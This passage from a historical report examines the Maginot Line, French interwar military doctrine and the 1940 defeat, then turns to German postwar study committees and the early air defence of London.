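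The planners still had to choose between a few huge underground forts and many small blockhouses. Each blockhouse was cheaper than a fort and harder to find and destroy. But the commission that drew up the plans feared that men in blockhouses would fight in small groups connected only by field telephone, whereas in a large fort their officers could always watch them. The generals chose the large forts because they wanted closer control, the same concern that had led the army to forbid its combat groups to improvise.

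André Maginot was a politician who had been badly wounded as a sergeant in 1914. In 1922, during his first term as war minister, he told parliament that victory could not make up for the damage of an invasion. He became war minister again in November 1929, argued that France needed strong defences before it could safely make peace with Germany, and got parliament to fund them. The law of 14 January 1930 paid for forts facing Germany and, in the Alps, Italy. Maginot died in 1932, and his name came into general use for the Line only about five years later.

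A second law, of 6 July 1934, extended the fortifications and covered a few key points further north. In *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025), an extract from his book on the Line, Passmore counts 19 large artillery forts and 32 smaller infantry forts between Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, and the Rhine. The river had only concrete machine-gun posts, and the "new fronts" of 1934 were weaker than the old ones. At La Ferté, the last fort at the western end, the crew had machine guns and anti-tank guns but no artillery. The Saar gap had mostly blockhouses, although army propaganda suggested that the whole Line was impregnable.

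### Inside Hackenberg

Hackenberg, the largest of these forts, stood on a hill between the valleys of the Moselle and the Nied, on the most direct route from Germany to Paris. Like the others, it was an *ouvrage*, an underground fort made of separate fighting blocks joined by tunnels, so a visitor outside would have seen little more than a wooded hill with some concrete and steel. The blocks were several hundred metres ahead of the living quarters.

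The engineers planned 24 blocks and built 17. Four had quick-firing 75-millimetre guns with a range of up to 12 kilometres, and two had 135-millimetre howitzers, which lob heavier shells over obstacles. The others had a mix of machine guns, mortars and anti-tank guns, some in revolving turrets and some in fixed steel domes. Several fired sideways along the Line instead of towards Germany, which protected the guns from direct fire and let them hit attackers in front of the next position. Neighbouring forts could shell each other's roofs to clear off enemy infantry, because the concrete was thick enough to withstand it.

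People and supplies entered through the munitions entrance, since the "personnel entrance" was really an emergency exit. From there a narrow-gauge electric railway ran into the hill, where the tunnels lay under as much as 96 metres of earth and rock. The crew of about 1,000 had a power station, kitchens, an infirmary, ammunition stores and dormitories near the entrance. Beyond these, the main tunnel forked towards the two halves of the fort, and shafts with lifts and stairs led up to the blocks.

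Hackenberg cost more than 170 million francs, not counting its weapons, and was a remarkable piece of engineering. But soldiers who later spent months in the forts complained of cold, damp and artificial light, and called the resulting state of mind *bétonite*, or "concretitis".

### What the Line was for

The Line's first purpose was to cover mobilisation. If the Germans attacked without warning, the forts had to hold them for about three weeks while reservists assembled behind the Line. The forts did not have to win a war or hold out for ever.

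The second purpose was to reduce the number of soldiers needed for defence. In theory, a fort crew with good guns and thick concrete could hold ground that would otherwise need several times as many men, which would free the army's best mobile divisions to go elsewhere. In practice the Line also needed infantry between the forts, artillery behind them and engineers to maintain it. The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?* reports Passmore's view that the army put too many men there, partly because officers connected with the fortifications had become an influential lobby.

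The Line's third purpose was to make Germany attack somewhere else, in practice through Belgium. The French hoped their mobile forces would meet the Germans there, away from the mines and factories France had lost in 1914. Such an attack was also likely to bring Britain into the war. The Line therefore did not imply an unthinking faith in defence, as Vinen points out in *Bunker Mentality*, a review of Passmore's book.

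The better the Line worked, the more likely it was that the main battle would be fought in open country, with both armies moving. The French army of the early 1930s was badly prepared for that kind of battle because it relied on one-year conscripts, central control of artillery and carefully timed advances.

### What it cost

Ng puts the cost of the Line at about 5.3 billion francs, and History Today at around six billion, so Hackenberg alone accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the total. Some accounts give about three billion, probably because they count only the original programme.

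The Line's share of defence spending is harder to calculate, because construction took about ten years and the franc lost much of its value after 1936. As a rough estimate, 5.3 billion francs over ten years is 530 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the 13 billion that France spent on defence in 1937. Most of the building came earlier, when budgets were smaller and each franc bought more, so the true share was somewhat higher, but probably under a tenth. The navy took 20 to 25 per cent of the defence budget from 1925 to 1935. In 1938 it received another 2.2 billion francs for a single base, at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria.

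The encyclopedia article *Maginot Line* gives the traditional criticism that France should have spent the "immense amounts of money" on tanks and aircraft. The Line's small share of total spending makes this look exaggerated, but the critics have a point about the early 1930s. Most of the army's budget then went on pay and upkeep, and until 1936 fortification was the only item with substantial funding over several years, so it took a large part of the money for anything new.

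France would not necessarily have been better off spending the money on tanks instead of the Maginot Line. Tanks and aircraft bought in 1931 would have been badly out of date by 1940, whereas concrete fortifications last much longer. From 1936 the government funded modern weapons, beginning with a 14-billion-franc programme. By then the shortage of factories and trained men was probably as serious as the shortage of money.

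### Why France chose defence

The political scientist Barry Posen gave one of several explanations for these choices in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which emphasised the balance of power. Like Snyder, he expected armies to prefer attack if politicians left them alone, but he thought politicians would step in when a stronger neighbour threatened the country. France could not defeat Germany by itself, so it needed Britain to share the burden. A defensive strategy gave the British time to arrive and made it clear who had started the war.

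This accounts well for the plan to fight a long war alongside allies. It explains the timing less well, since the army issued its instructions in 1921, when Germany was almost disarmed and French troops were on the Rhine. It also does little to explain why French attacks had to be so slow, because a country waiting for its allies still needs to be able to counterattack quickly.

Elizabeth Kier, another political scientist, argued in *Culture and Military Doctrine* (1995), and later in her book *Imagining War*, that French politicians fought over conscription mainly because of what it meant for their own power. The left feared that professional soldiers might turn against the Republic, and wanted short service to keep the army close to the people. The right wanted longer service. French officers were convinced that men with only a year's training could defend but not attack, so after the left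 won one-year service in 1928, they could see no alternative to a defensive doctrine.

In Snyder's account, officers had held the same belief before 1914, but with three-year service they prepared to attack. The comparison supports Kier's view that the belief itself mattered, and it tells against the idea that armies always choose the offensive. But the dates cause some trouble for her argument as well:

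| Year | Military service | Doctrine and fortification |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Two years | New instructions on methodical battle |
| 1923 | 18 months | |
| 1927 | 18 months | Army council agrees on large forts |
| 1928 | One year | |
| 1930 | One year | Law funding the Line; French troops leave the Rhineland |
| 1935 | Two years, effective from 1936 | |
| 1936 | Two years | Revised instructions |

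The army had adopted methodical battle seven years before one-year service, and had agreed on the forts a year before it. Kier's explanation therefore works less well for how French soldiers learned to fight than for the change in war plans at the end of the 1920s, when the French gave up their early ideas of marching into Germany. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the historian Douglas Porch also rejects her view that doctrine led to France's defeat, and blames poor execution instead.

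Robert Doughty gives more weight to the war. In his 1974 article, he writes that French commanders had learned its lessons "too well" and could imagine only another war like it. His book *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) traces methodical battle in detail to the firepower and losses of 1914–18. On this evidence, the doctrine meets the first of the four conditions, the borrowed model, more clearly than anything in the French plans of 1914. The evidence that the Line meets it is more mixed, because its planners were also thinking about birth rates, railway timetables and the end of the occupation.

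Doughty found that politics mattered too, especially in the argument over tanks. French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", an army of citizens who would rise to defend their country but would not start a war. General Jean-Baptiste Estienne had proposed an early form of armoured division in 1922. The idea became much harder to win support for in 1934, when Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant-colonel, called for a force of six armoured divisions with 100,000 professional soldiers and suggested that it might strike first. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, thought this a threat to peace. People argued about whether a professional army was safe for the Republic instead of what tanks could do. Many generals also had military objections. General Eugène Debeney, a former chief of staff, predicted in 1935 that tank units attacking on their own would report a brilliant success, then call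 for help in vain a few days later.

Eugenia Kiesling's *Arming Against Hitler* (1996) comes closest to joining these explanations. She argues that French leaders committed themselves to an army of reservists but failed to train them properly, so the generals needed a doctrine that poorly trained men could carry out. Methodical battle met that need, and officers persuaded themselves that it was also the best way to fight. This resembles Snyder's account of Schlieffen's staff, who came to believe that the plan they needed would work. Hughes's *To the Maginot Line* (1971) is more sympathetic and denies that the decision to fortify was simply a case of bad planning.

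Passmore's *The Maginot Line* (2025) rejects the idea that the French had a single "Maginot mentality". The plans came out of disputes among generals, parties and ministers, and many officers disliked the forts from the start. Ambitious young men wanted to serve in the colonies or the light infantry, and the army sometimes sent officers to the fortress regiments as a punishment. Passmore also thinks historians have overemphasized national trauma, since most French people, including many who hated war, accepted that the country had to defend itself.

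Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* describes the Line as a modernising project, as ambitious for its time as the Hoover Dam, and as part of a "hubristic project to restore hierarchy" in the army and in society after the upheaval of the war. Planners borrowed from the new science of management and hoped to organise soldiers, machines and even rivers and forests into one system. They also hoped the Line would help bind Alsace and Lorraine, where most people spoke German dialects, to the rest of France.

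The part about hierarchy is well supported, above all by the commission's wish to keep men where their officers could watch them. It explains why the French dug Hackenberg into a hill instead of scattering blockhouses across the same ground. It is less convincing as a reason for fortifying the frontier at all. The approaching withdrawal from the Rhineland and the weeks needed to mobilise were probably reason enough for that, whatever the generals thought about discipline.

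## 1936 to 1940: the Belgian plan, the Ardennes and the defeat of France

The French built the Maginot Line partly to push a German attack north into Belgium, where France's best divisions would meet it. Those divisions had to reach good positions in Belgium before the Germans did. A 1920 agreement had let the French and Belgian armies prepare together. On 7 March 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland and France did nothing to stop them. Belgium then ended the agreement and returned to neutrality.

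French troops now had to wait outside Belgium until the Germans attacked it, and the French and Belgian staffs could not plan together openly. The Belgians passed on some information about their defences, but by May 1940 each side knew only the general outline of the other's plans. King Leopold III refused to let French forces in early. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), the French intended to enter anyway if necessary, but Leopold did not know this. General Michel's 1911 plan had met much the same difficulty.

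The alternative was to fortify the Belgian border as heavily as the German one. The French government publicly supported a continuous barrier along the frontiers but, according to History Today, provided much less money than this required because Édouard Daladier, the war minister and later prime minister, began to realise the cost. The northern border stayed weak, and the army still had to decide how far into Belgium it would go.

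### The Dyle-Breda plan, step by step

General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, had three lines to choose from when war began in September 1939. His armies could stay behind field defences on the French border. They could make a short move to the river Escaut, or Scheldt, and hold a line through Tournai and Ghent. Or they could go as far as the Dyle, a small river east of Brussels, and hold a line from Antwerp through Louvain, Wavre and Namur to Givet on the Meuse. The Dyle line was 70 to 80 kilometres shorter than the others, so it needed fewer divisions. It was also well forward of the factories around Lille, but the Allies had to reach it before the Germans did.

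Gamelin grew bolder over the next six months:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Gamelin prefers the Escaut, because the Germans have moved so fast in Poland |
| 24 October | He allows an advance beyond the Escaut only if the French can get there before the Germans |
| 9–17 November | The French and British adopt the Dyle line |
| By December | The Seventh Army leaves the general reserve for the Channel end of the front |
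| 12 March 1940 | Gamelin orders the Seventh Army to go on to Breda, in the southern Netherlands |

The Seventh Army, under General Henri Giraud, contained some of the best and most mobile French divisions. As a reserve, it could have gone wherever the Germans broke through. Gamelin wanted it at Breda to link up with the Dutch, whose ten divisions would then join the Allies. He also wanted to keep the Germans away from the mouth of the Scheldt and from air bases near Britain. Giraud's men were 175 kilometres from Breda and the Germans only 90, so if both sides set off together, the French had to move nearly twice as fast to arrive at the same time.

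General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, objected to the plan. Porch (2022), in *France in the Age of Total War*, reports that Georges's biographer suggested the disaster might have been smaller if Georges had held Gamelin's post. Ng is more sympathetic to Gamelin. The advance would support Belgium and protect French industry, and the French expected the Belgians and Dutch to delay the Germans long enough for the Allies to dig in. Ng thinks doing nothing was also very risky.

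At first, Gamelin had also guessed the German plan correctly. The first three German drafts, written between October 1939 and January 1940, all put the main attack in Belgium. On 10 January a German aircraft carrying secret papers about this attack came down in Belgium. The Germans then reconsidered, and on 24 February moved their main effort south to the Ardennes. Gamelin added Breda to his plan 17 days later.

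Passmore thinks the Belgian advance owed much to officers who rejected a purely defensive war. By contrast, Armée de Terre (2019), the French army's own study of its training between the wars, reports that the high command preferred rigid defence more than ever during the "Phoney War", the quiet months before May 1940, and that Gamelin expected to stop any breakthrough from fixed positions. The two views are compatible, because the French planned to advance quickly into Belgium and then defend fixed positions there.

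### The Ardennes and General Prételat's exercise

The advance would pivot on the Meuse near Sedan. The Second Army, under General Charles Huntziger, held Sedan and the ground to the east, and General André Corap's Ninth Army held the river to the north-west. Some of the weakest French divisions were in this sector because the Ardennes lay in front of it. Pétain had called these wooded hills "impenetrable", provided the army took special measures to destroy an enemy coming out of them. Gamelin called them the best tank obstacle in Europe. The general staff thought the Germans would need five to nine days to get through the hills and at least two weeks to reach the Meuse.

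General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the Second Army in a war, tested this in 1938. In his exercise the Germans attacked through the Ardennes with seven divisions, four of them motorised infantry, and two tank brigades. The French defence collapsed. Prételat's timings turned out to be remarkably accurate:

| | General staff | Prételat, 1938 | Germans, May 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
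| Time to reach the Meuse | Two weeks at best | 60 hours | 57 hours |
| Time to cross it | | One more day | About one more day |

German infantry crossed the Meuse on the afternoon of 13 May. Some accounts put the crossing 57 hours into the attack, but 57 hours after dawn on 10 May was the afternoon of 12 May, when the Germans were entering Sedan.

The defeat in the exercise was so complete that some officers doubted whether to publish it, in case it damaged morale. Prételat's critics accused him of pessimism. Other accounts say that the high command found the war games of 1938 reassuring, because the forest and the river together would still give France time to bring up troops. That reasoning works only if the Germans stopped at the Meuse. An army that fought as the French did, in timed steps behind its artillery, would have needed days there to bring up guns and shells, but Prételat had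 allowed the Germans only one day. So the French may have misjudged the forest less than they misjudged what the Germans would do when they came out of it.

The French had little reason to trust the Ardennes as a barrier, because two German armies had marched through the forests in August 1914 and beaten them there. Those armies went mostly on foot, which is easier in a forest than moving thousands of lorries along a few narrow roads. Even so, a planner who expected a repeat of 1914 would have taken more care over defending Sedan.

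Prételat reported weak points in the frontier defences in December 1938 and planned improvements the following April, but the army had hardly begun them when war broke out. Sedan had 42 bunkers around it in September 1939. Builders added 61 by May 1940, but most were unfinished, lacking gun shutters and in some cases back doors. The Second Army poured most of its concrete further east, near the end of the Maginot Line, where the generals expected more trouble.

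The 55th Infantry Division, which held Sedan, consisted mainly of reservists, most of them over thirty. They spent the winter on building work and had little time to train. One lieutenant, Delas, got 15 days' confinement for ordering practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament who visited in March 1940, told Daladier and Gamelin that the defences were "rudimentary, not to say embryonic". In April Huntziger asked for four more divisions to work on the defences but got none.

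### Warnings from Poland and from the frontier

The French could also learn from the war in Poland, which Germany invaded on 1 September 1939 and defeated in about five weeks. General Paul Armengaud, a French airman sent to Poland, reported that the Germans used tanks and aircraft together to break through a front and then drove deep behind it. He warned that they could do the same in France.

The Polish campaign led Gamelin to prefer the Escaut at first, although he had dropped this caution by November. According to Porch, it also showed the French the value of massed tanks. By May 1940 they had three light mechanised divisions, which belonged to the cavalry, and four heavy armoured divisions. But they had formed the heavy divisions only between January and April that year, and still expected them to fight within the methodical battle. Armée de Terre blames the high command's own lack of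 training and experience for its failure to learn more from Poland.

Neither the French nor the German high command believed that Poland had shown what would happen in the west. Walther von Brauchitsch, who commanded the German army, and his chief of staff, Franz Halder, told Hitler that fast armoured attacks had worked against a poor eastern European army but would fail against the French.

More specific warnings arrived in the spring. In March, Swiss intelligence found six or seven German armoured divisions near the borders of Luxembourg and Belgium. French airmen saw the Germans building pontoon bridges on the Luxembourg border. On 30 April the French military attaché in Bern reported that the main attack would come at Sedan between 8 and 10 May. The Allies had also received warnings of attacks on Switzerland and in the Balkans, so the correct warnings were harder to pick out than they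 seem now.

The American historian Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), blames the defeat on how the Allies used their intelligence. He thinks their sources were better than Germany's, but their intelligence officers had no regular part in planning and did not test Gamelin's assumptions. In Germany, intelligence officers played the Allies in war games. One of them, Ulrich Liss, made the French and British react slowly to a surprise in the Ardennes, because he thought they would. The results helped persuade Halder that the plan could work. May's explanation does not depend on the French having planned for the last war, since an army can fail to test its assumptions whatever war it expects.

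### The two sides in May 1940

The Germans did not win by having more of everything:

| | Germany | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 141 | 135 |
| Guns | 7,378 | 13,974 |
| Tanks | About 2,450 | 3,400 to 4,100 French, plus British |
| Motor vehicles | 120,000 | 300,000 French, plus British |
| Aircraft in the campaign | About 3,500 | Disputed |

The count of aircraft depends on which ones are excluded. Porch cites the French historian Patrick Facon, who leaves out obsolete machines and counts 1,013 French front-line aircraft and 416 British ones in France, giving the Germans an advantage of about two and a half to one. The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, regards German superiority in numbers and quality as a myth. He argues that the Allies kept too many aircraft on distant airfields or in Britain. Porch accepts part of this but thinks the French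 also had real shortages and many inferior aircraft.

The important difference in tanks was how each army grouped them. The Germans put about 2,500 into ten armoured divisions. By Ng's count, the French armoured and mechanised divisions had about 1,000, and most other French tanks were in battalions supporting the infantry. Many French tanks also had no radio, and a typical French tank commander had to load or fire the gun as well as direct the crew.

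Frieser calls the German army of 1940 "semi-modern". A long column of infantry followed its 16 armoured and motorised divisions, and horses pulled most of the supplies. Germany placed about 45 divisions opposite the Ardennes, including seven of its ten armoured divisions, and about 29 opposite Belgium and the Netherlands, including the other three armoured divisions.

### 10 to 20 May

The Germans invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg at dawn on 10 May. Leopold asked for help within hours, and the Allied armies drove into Belgium as planned. German glider troops landed on Eben-Emael, the key fort on the Belgian frontier, and it fell almost at once. When the French reached the Dyle, they found that the fortifications they expected did not exist. Most of their infantry was still coming up on foot.

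The French fought well there all the same. From 12 to 14 May their light mechanised divisions met German armour around Hannut, in one of the largest tank battles yet fought. They delayed the Germans and, according to Ng, inflicted about as much damage as they suffered. Other French troops then stopped the Germans at Gembloux. This was roughly the battle the French had planned for, and it suggests that their methods could work against tanks when the enemy came from the expected direction.

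Meanwhile General Heinz Guderian's corps, with three armoured divisions, about 60,000 men and over 770 tanks, had come through the Ardennes. On 12 May it took the town of Sedan, on the near bank of the Meuse, without a fight. Guderian was short of mobile artillery and would not wait for more, so he asked for air support instead. The air force had nearly 1,500 aircraft available and bombed the French positions for hours on 13 May. That afternoon German infantry crossed the river in rubber boats. Other German units crossed at Dinant and Monthermé the same day.

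Doughty warns against giving tanks and dive-bombers all the credit. The bombing wore down the morale of the 55th Division but destroyed few bunkers. Infantry and engineers captured the bunkers one by one, supported by guns firing directly at them from across the river. That evening French troops near the village of Bulson, behind Sedan, panicked and fled. *Case Yellow* (Porch, 2022) reconstructs the episode from the papers of a secret committee on suspicious withdrawals. Porch notes that panics are common in war, and that this one mattered because of where it happened. The panic is therefore poor evidence that French soldiers lacked the will to fight.

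On 14 May Allied bombers attacked the German bridges at Sedan and suffered heavy losses. The French 3rd Armoured Division had received its orders at 4 p.m. on 12 May and had to move 60 kilometres. Weapons and Warfare records that its last units arrived 38 hours later, at 6 a.m. on 14 May. Its heavy Char B tanks could run for only about two hours on difficult ground before they needed fuel, because their designers had based their range on the daily advances of the First World War. The French counterattacks around Sedan from 15 to 17 May were late and piecemeal.

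The high command also misread where the Germans were going. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* explains that Georges at first expected them to turn south-east to get behind the Maginot Line. Instead they turned west into the flank of the Ninth Army, which collapsed within days. Charles de Gaulle, then a colonel, attacked the Germans three times with the newly formed 4th Armoured Division. These attacks later became part of his legend, but Porch calls them improvised and ineffective.

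German commanders were nervous too. General Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's superior, worried so much about the exposed armoured columns that the two men quarrelled on 17 May and Guderian resigned for a few hours. Kleist feared roughly what the French general Debeney had predicted in 1935, that tanks that ran ahead of the infantry would soon need rescuing. On 19 May Prime Minister Paul Reynaud replaced Gamelin with Maxime Weygand, and the change delayed the Allies by about two days. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

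Ships evacuated 338,000 men from Dunkirk. The Germans attacked the remaining French armies on 5 June and entered Paris on 14 June. Marshal Pétain formed a new government and asked for an armistice, which came into force on 25 June.

### How the Line performed

For most of this time the crews of the strongest forts had little to do. The commander of one block at Hackenberg saw about 500 aircraft fly over on 10 May and put his men on alert. By 13 May his sector was quiet again. Passmore describes the crew spending the following weeks testing their weapons and waiting for electric trains to bring their food.

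La Ferté, the last fort in the west, fared worst. German infantry trained for attacks on the Line approached in mid-May and by 17 May had taken the hill overlooking the fort. On 18 May their artillery damaged the fort's steel domes and cratered the ground around it. Engineers then climbed onto the roof and dropped explosives and smoke bombs inside. Gunners at Chesnois, the neighbouring fort, had been shelling the area, but French commanders ordered them to stop in case they hit a relief force, which never reached La Ferté. The fort's commander repeatedly asked permission to leave, and his superiors refused. By the morning of 19 May the whole crew, 106 men by Passmore's count, were dead or dying. Most suffocated in the tunnel, wearing gas masks that could not protect them from so much carbon monoxide.

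The French lost the fort mainly because they lost the ground around it. Its only support was distant, and the guns that protected it best stopped firing when the crew most needed them.

On 14 June six German divisions attacked the weakly fortified Saar gap between Saint-Avold and Puttelange. The French fell back after a heavy bombardment and an infantry assault. By then German columns were also moving behind the Line from the west. Passmore calls the result the second-largest encirclement battle of the Second World War, after Kyiv in 1941.

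The forts in the Alps did best. Italy declared war on 10 June and had about 300,000 men on this front, roughly twice as many as the French. On the coast road at Menton, a concrete post with seven men held up the Italian advance, supported by artillery from larger forts. The Italians did not break through the main defences anywhere, although steep mountains and bad weather also helped the French.

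Many forts in the north-east were still holding out at the armistice and surrendered only when the French command ordered them to. The crew of Schoenenbourg, in Alsace, handed it over on 1 July. A plaque at the entrance says that they had not been defeated.

All this makes it hard to blame the fortifications themselves. The strongest criticism of the Line is that too many men were stationed behind it. Ng counts 36 French divisions there against about 19 German ones. Even during the German breakthrough, the French sent heavy tanks from the Sedan area to help La Ferté. Passmore, who rejects most criticisms of the Line, agrees that the army's heavy commitment to it hampered the operation in Belgium.

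### Failures that came from expecting a slow war

French commanders often knew what they wanted to do but could not do it in time. Gamelin's headquarters had no radio, and he relied on telephones and messengers. Neither he nor Georges had a complete staff, so officers drove back and forth between them every day. The army had spent barely 0.15 per cent of its budget on radios. It worried that the enemy would listen in, so it banned their use during the Phoney War, when units might have practised with them.

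Porch gives an example from the end of the campaign. On the morning of 31 May, Captain Paul Gail saw German infantry two kilometres away, crossing a canal near Dunkirk by boat. His own guns could not reach them, so he asked for heavier artillery, which opened fire the next day. Another captain recalled that old tractors pulled most of the heavy guns at 6 to 10 kilometres an hour, and that the guns arrived one to three days late. Porch judges that many French practices were "engraved in 1918".

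The medieval historian Marc Bloch, who served as a staff officer in the campaign, reached the same conclusion within months. In *Strange Defeat*, written in 1940, he said French leaders were "incapable of thinking in terms of a new war". Bloch is a valuable witness because he saw the French confusion at close quarters, but he could not see how confused the German headquarters were.

Frieser's research complicates Bloch's explanation. He found that Germany had also armed itself for a long war like the last one, and that its generals had no settled theory of lightning war and were astonished by their own success. Doughty similarly sees the German plan as an old-fashioned attempt to encircle the enemy, much like Sedan in 1870. According to Frieser, the Germans benefited from officers trained to act on their own judgement, who adapted quickly when an opportunity appeared. If he is right, both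 armies expected something like the First World War, and the French were much slower to respond when the war turned out differently.

France had recovered from an equally bad start in 1914, when Joffre had nearly two weeks to regroup before the Battle of the Marne. In 1940 the Germans reached the sea from the Meuse in one week. A French command working at the pace of 1918 might have coped in the time Joffre had, but it had little chance of doing so in a week.

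### Failures that had other causes

The advance to Breda and the missing reserve are much harder to blame on the last war. Gamelin sent the Seventh Army to the far end of the front, and so gave up the reserve that French doctrine relied on to seal off a breach. Seven divisions remained behind the two armies on the Meuse, and he could have brought others from behind the Maginot Line, but he had no other force like the Seventh Army, which was more than 200 kilometres away when the Germans crossed at Sedan.

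May places great weight on this mistake and on German luck. If the Germans had kept to their January 1940 plan, they would have faced the best French and British divisions, which had more tanks and many more guns. History Today similarly argues that the original plan would not have been so immediately disastrous for France. The French would still have had slow headquarters and too few radios, but they would have had much more time to make up for them.

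Weakness in the air had several causes. French factories were small and old-fashioned, and in 1937 production almost stopped while the government nationalised most of the industry and moved plants away from Paris. In March 1938 General Joseph Vuillemin, the new head of the air force, warned that it would not survive two weeks of war. The next rearmament plan called for 1,878 aircraft in its first stage, but only 433 had arrived by April 1939. Britain sent only 14 of its 42 fighter squadrons to France. These problems had little to do with the experience of trench warfare. But the French also held aircraft back for later battles because they expected a long war, while the Germans used nearly everything at once. That part of the failure, like the slow telephones and the late artillery, came from planning for the previous war.

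### The four conditions in 1940

The verdict depends on whether the charge is against the forts, the way the army fought or the plan for Belgium:

| Condition | Maginot Line | Doctrine and communications | Dyle-Breda plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed model | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Costly commitment | Met | Met | Mostly not met |
| Relevant difference | Mostly not met | Met | Met |
| Failure caused by that difference | Not met | Met for the failure to recover, doubtful for the breakthrough | Mostly not met |

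The Maginot Line is the weakest of this report's three examples of planning for the previous war, although it is the usual symbol of such planning. Its forts did most of what their builders intended, and the Germans went round the strongest of them, as the French had hoped. The French army's mistake was to keep so many divisions there after the Line had diverted the German attack.

The plan for Belgium was partly a response to 1914, when the Germans had come through Belgium and occupied much of French industry. But Gamelin also had good evidence of what the Germans intended in 1939, and he was right about it until February 1940. He could have changed the plan with a few orders. May thinks that promises to the British and hopes of encouraging the Belgians and the Dutch had made this politically awkward, but political awkwardness is a much weaker constraint than concrete fortifications or ten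 years of training. France was defeated because Gamelin had misjudged where the enemy would attack and had moved his reserve, which could happen in any war.

The charge of planning for the previous war fits French doctrine and communications well, because the army's methods dated from 1918 and were too slow against the Germans. That slowness explains France's failure to recover after 13 May much better than it explains the German breakthrough at Sedan, where the defenders were poorly trained and their bunkers were half-built.

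It is hard to say whether the slow command or the missing reserve did more harm. If the Seventh Army had still been in reserve, even a slow command might have had enough troops nearby to contain the Germans at the Meuse. But the 3rd Armoured Division, with some of the best tanks in the world, was close to Sedan on the morning of 14 May, and the French failed to use it in time.

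## Other uses of the last war: Germany, Britain and Israel

The German army that beat the French had also taken its methods from the First World War, so the slow methods that the French army kept from 1918 do not show that drawing on the last war is itself a mistake. The British based both a successful air defence system and badly wrong casualty forecasts on the same German air raids. Israel twice built an expensive barrier with its recent fighting in mind, and each time an enemy broke through within hours.

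### Seeckt's committees

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and the general staff. In October 1919 General Hans von Seeckt took over the Troop Office, which was the general staff under another name, and he commanded the whole army from 1920 to 1926. That December he ordered a study of the war while officers still remembered it clearly. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, counts 57 committees, each with four questions to answer:

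1. What situations arose in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
2. How well did prewar ideas deal with them?
3. What guidelines had come out of using the new weapons?
4. Which new problems had nobody solved yet?

Officers had to judge their own prewar doctrine to answer the second question, and admit what they did not know to answer the fourth. Foch had done neither when he wrote about Manchuria in 1905.

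The committees studied subjects from air power to river crossings, and seven of them dealt with leadership. More than 500 officers eventually took part. One group considered why Germany's offensives in the west had failed. *Transformation of the German Reichsheer* (Skinner, 2006) reports that the group found no major fault in the old aim of surrounding and destroying the enemy. The problem was that attackers moved too slowly. They could break into a defended position, but they crossed it on foot, with their guns and supplies lagging behind, while the defender brought up reserves by rail and closed the gap. The French had slowed their infantry to the pace of the artillery, but the Germans looked for ways to make everything else faster.

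Their new manual on how infantry, artillery and other arms should fight together, *Führung und Gefecht der verbundenen Waffen*, is dated 1 September 1921, five weeks before the French instructions that officers called a gospel. A second part followed on 30 June 1923. In the introduction, Seeckt said that the manual assumed the strength and weapons of a modern great power, not those of the army the treaty allowed. The manual told commanders to stay near the front, give short spoken orders and act before they had a complete picture, and warned them against textbook solutions. A related manual for infantry squads taught that doing nothing was worse than choosing the wrong method.

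The Germans also tested their ideas. In 1922 they held an exercise with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains. Seeckt reported that much about the vehicles' tactical use was still unclear, and he told all staffs to study the results. Later exercises used cars covered in plywood as tanks and motorcycles as aircraft. Seeckt also tolerated a good deal of argument. When two lieutenants, Ernst Jünger and Kurt Hesse, publicly attacked the army for keeping prewar ideas, he mocked them in print, but Hesse went on to lecture at the army's schools.

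The Germans reached different conclusions from the French partly because they studied the war better, but also because their circumstances differed. According to Showalter's *Seeckt, Hans von*, Seeckt spent much of the war in the east and in Serbia, where armies still moved. Germany also had a small army of long-serving volunteers, who could learn difficult methods, and it had little hope of winning another long war. Seeckt described mobility as a way to make up for Germany's military weakness. The French might also have valued speed more if they had lost the war and kept only 100,000 professional soldiers.

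Vardi (2008), in *The Enigma of German Operational Theory*, entirely rejects the admiring view of Seeckt. In her account, he believed Germany had lost because its generals had departed from sound tradition, so he revived that tradition and added new technology. The army never asked whether battles of annihilation could win a war against several great powers, or what such a war would do to the economy. The committee's finding of no fault in encirclement fits her argument well, since it was the comfortable answer for an army trained in Schlieffen's ideas. Megargee (2020), in *Blind Spots in the German Army's Interwar Modernization*, likewise thinks the Germans completely missed some lessons of the war.

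Murray admires the committees, but he writes that the Germans ignored the strategic lessons of the war and repeated nearly every strategic mistake. They prepared for campaigns in central Europe and had neither the supply system nor the intelligence service for a world war. Seeckt's officers were honest mainly about the kind of fighting they already thought they were good at, which helped Germany win in 1940 but didn't help it avoid defeat in 1945.

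### The air defence of London

On 13 June 1917 German Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight and killed 162 people. More than 90 British aircraft took off to stop them but shot none down. That summer the government put Edward Ashmore, a gunner who had learned to fly, in charge of a single London Air Defence Area. He arranged guns, searchlights and fighter patrols in zones around the city, and balloons held up curtains of steel cable. Observers telephoned their sightings to a control room, where plotters moved counters across a large map so that Ashmore could see the whole raid. He later wrote that sightings usually reached the map within half a minute.

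Murray, who credits the point to another historian, says that this system brought the German bombing campaign of 1918 to a halt. The Germans did lose at least six of about 40 bombers in the last aeroplane raid on London, in May 1918. But they also needed their bombers in France, and Ashmore's full telephone network was not ready until September, after the raids had stopped. The British therefore ended the war with a promising system that had never faced a serious attack in its finished form.

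By the 1930s its weak point was warning time. Suppose bombers fly at 240 miles an hour, or 4 miles a minute, and observers first see them over the coast, 60 miles from London. The defenders have 15 minutes, and fighters could need nearly all of that to take off, form up and climb to 20,000 feet. Detecting the bombers 80 miles out to sea would give the defenders another 20 minutes.

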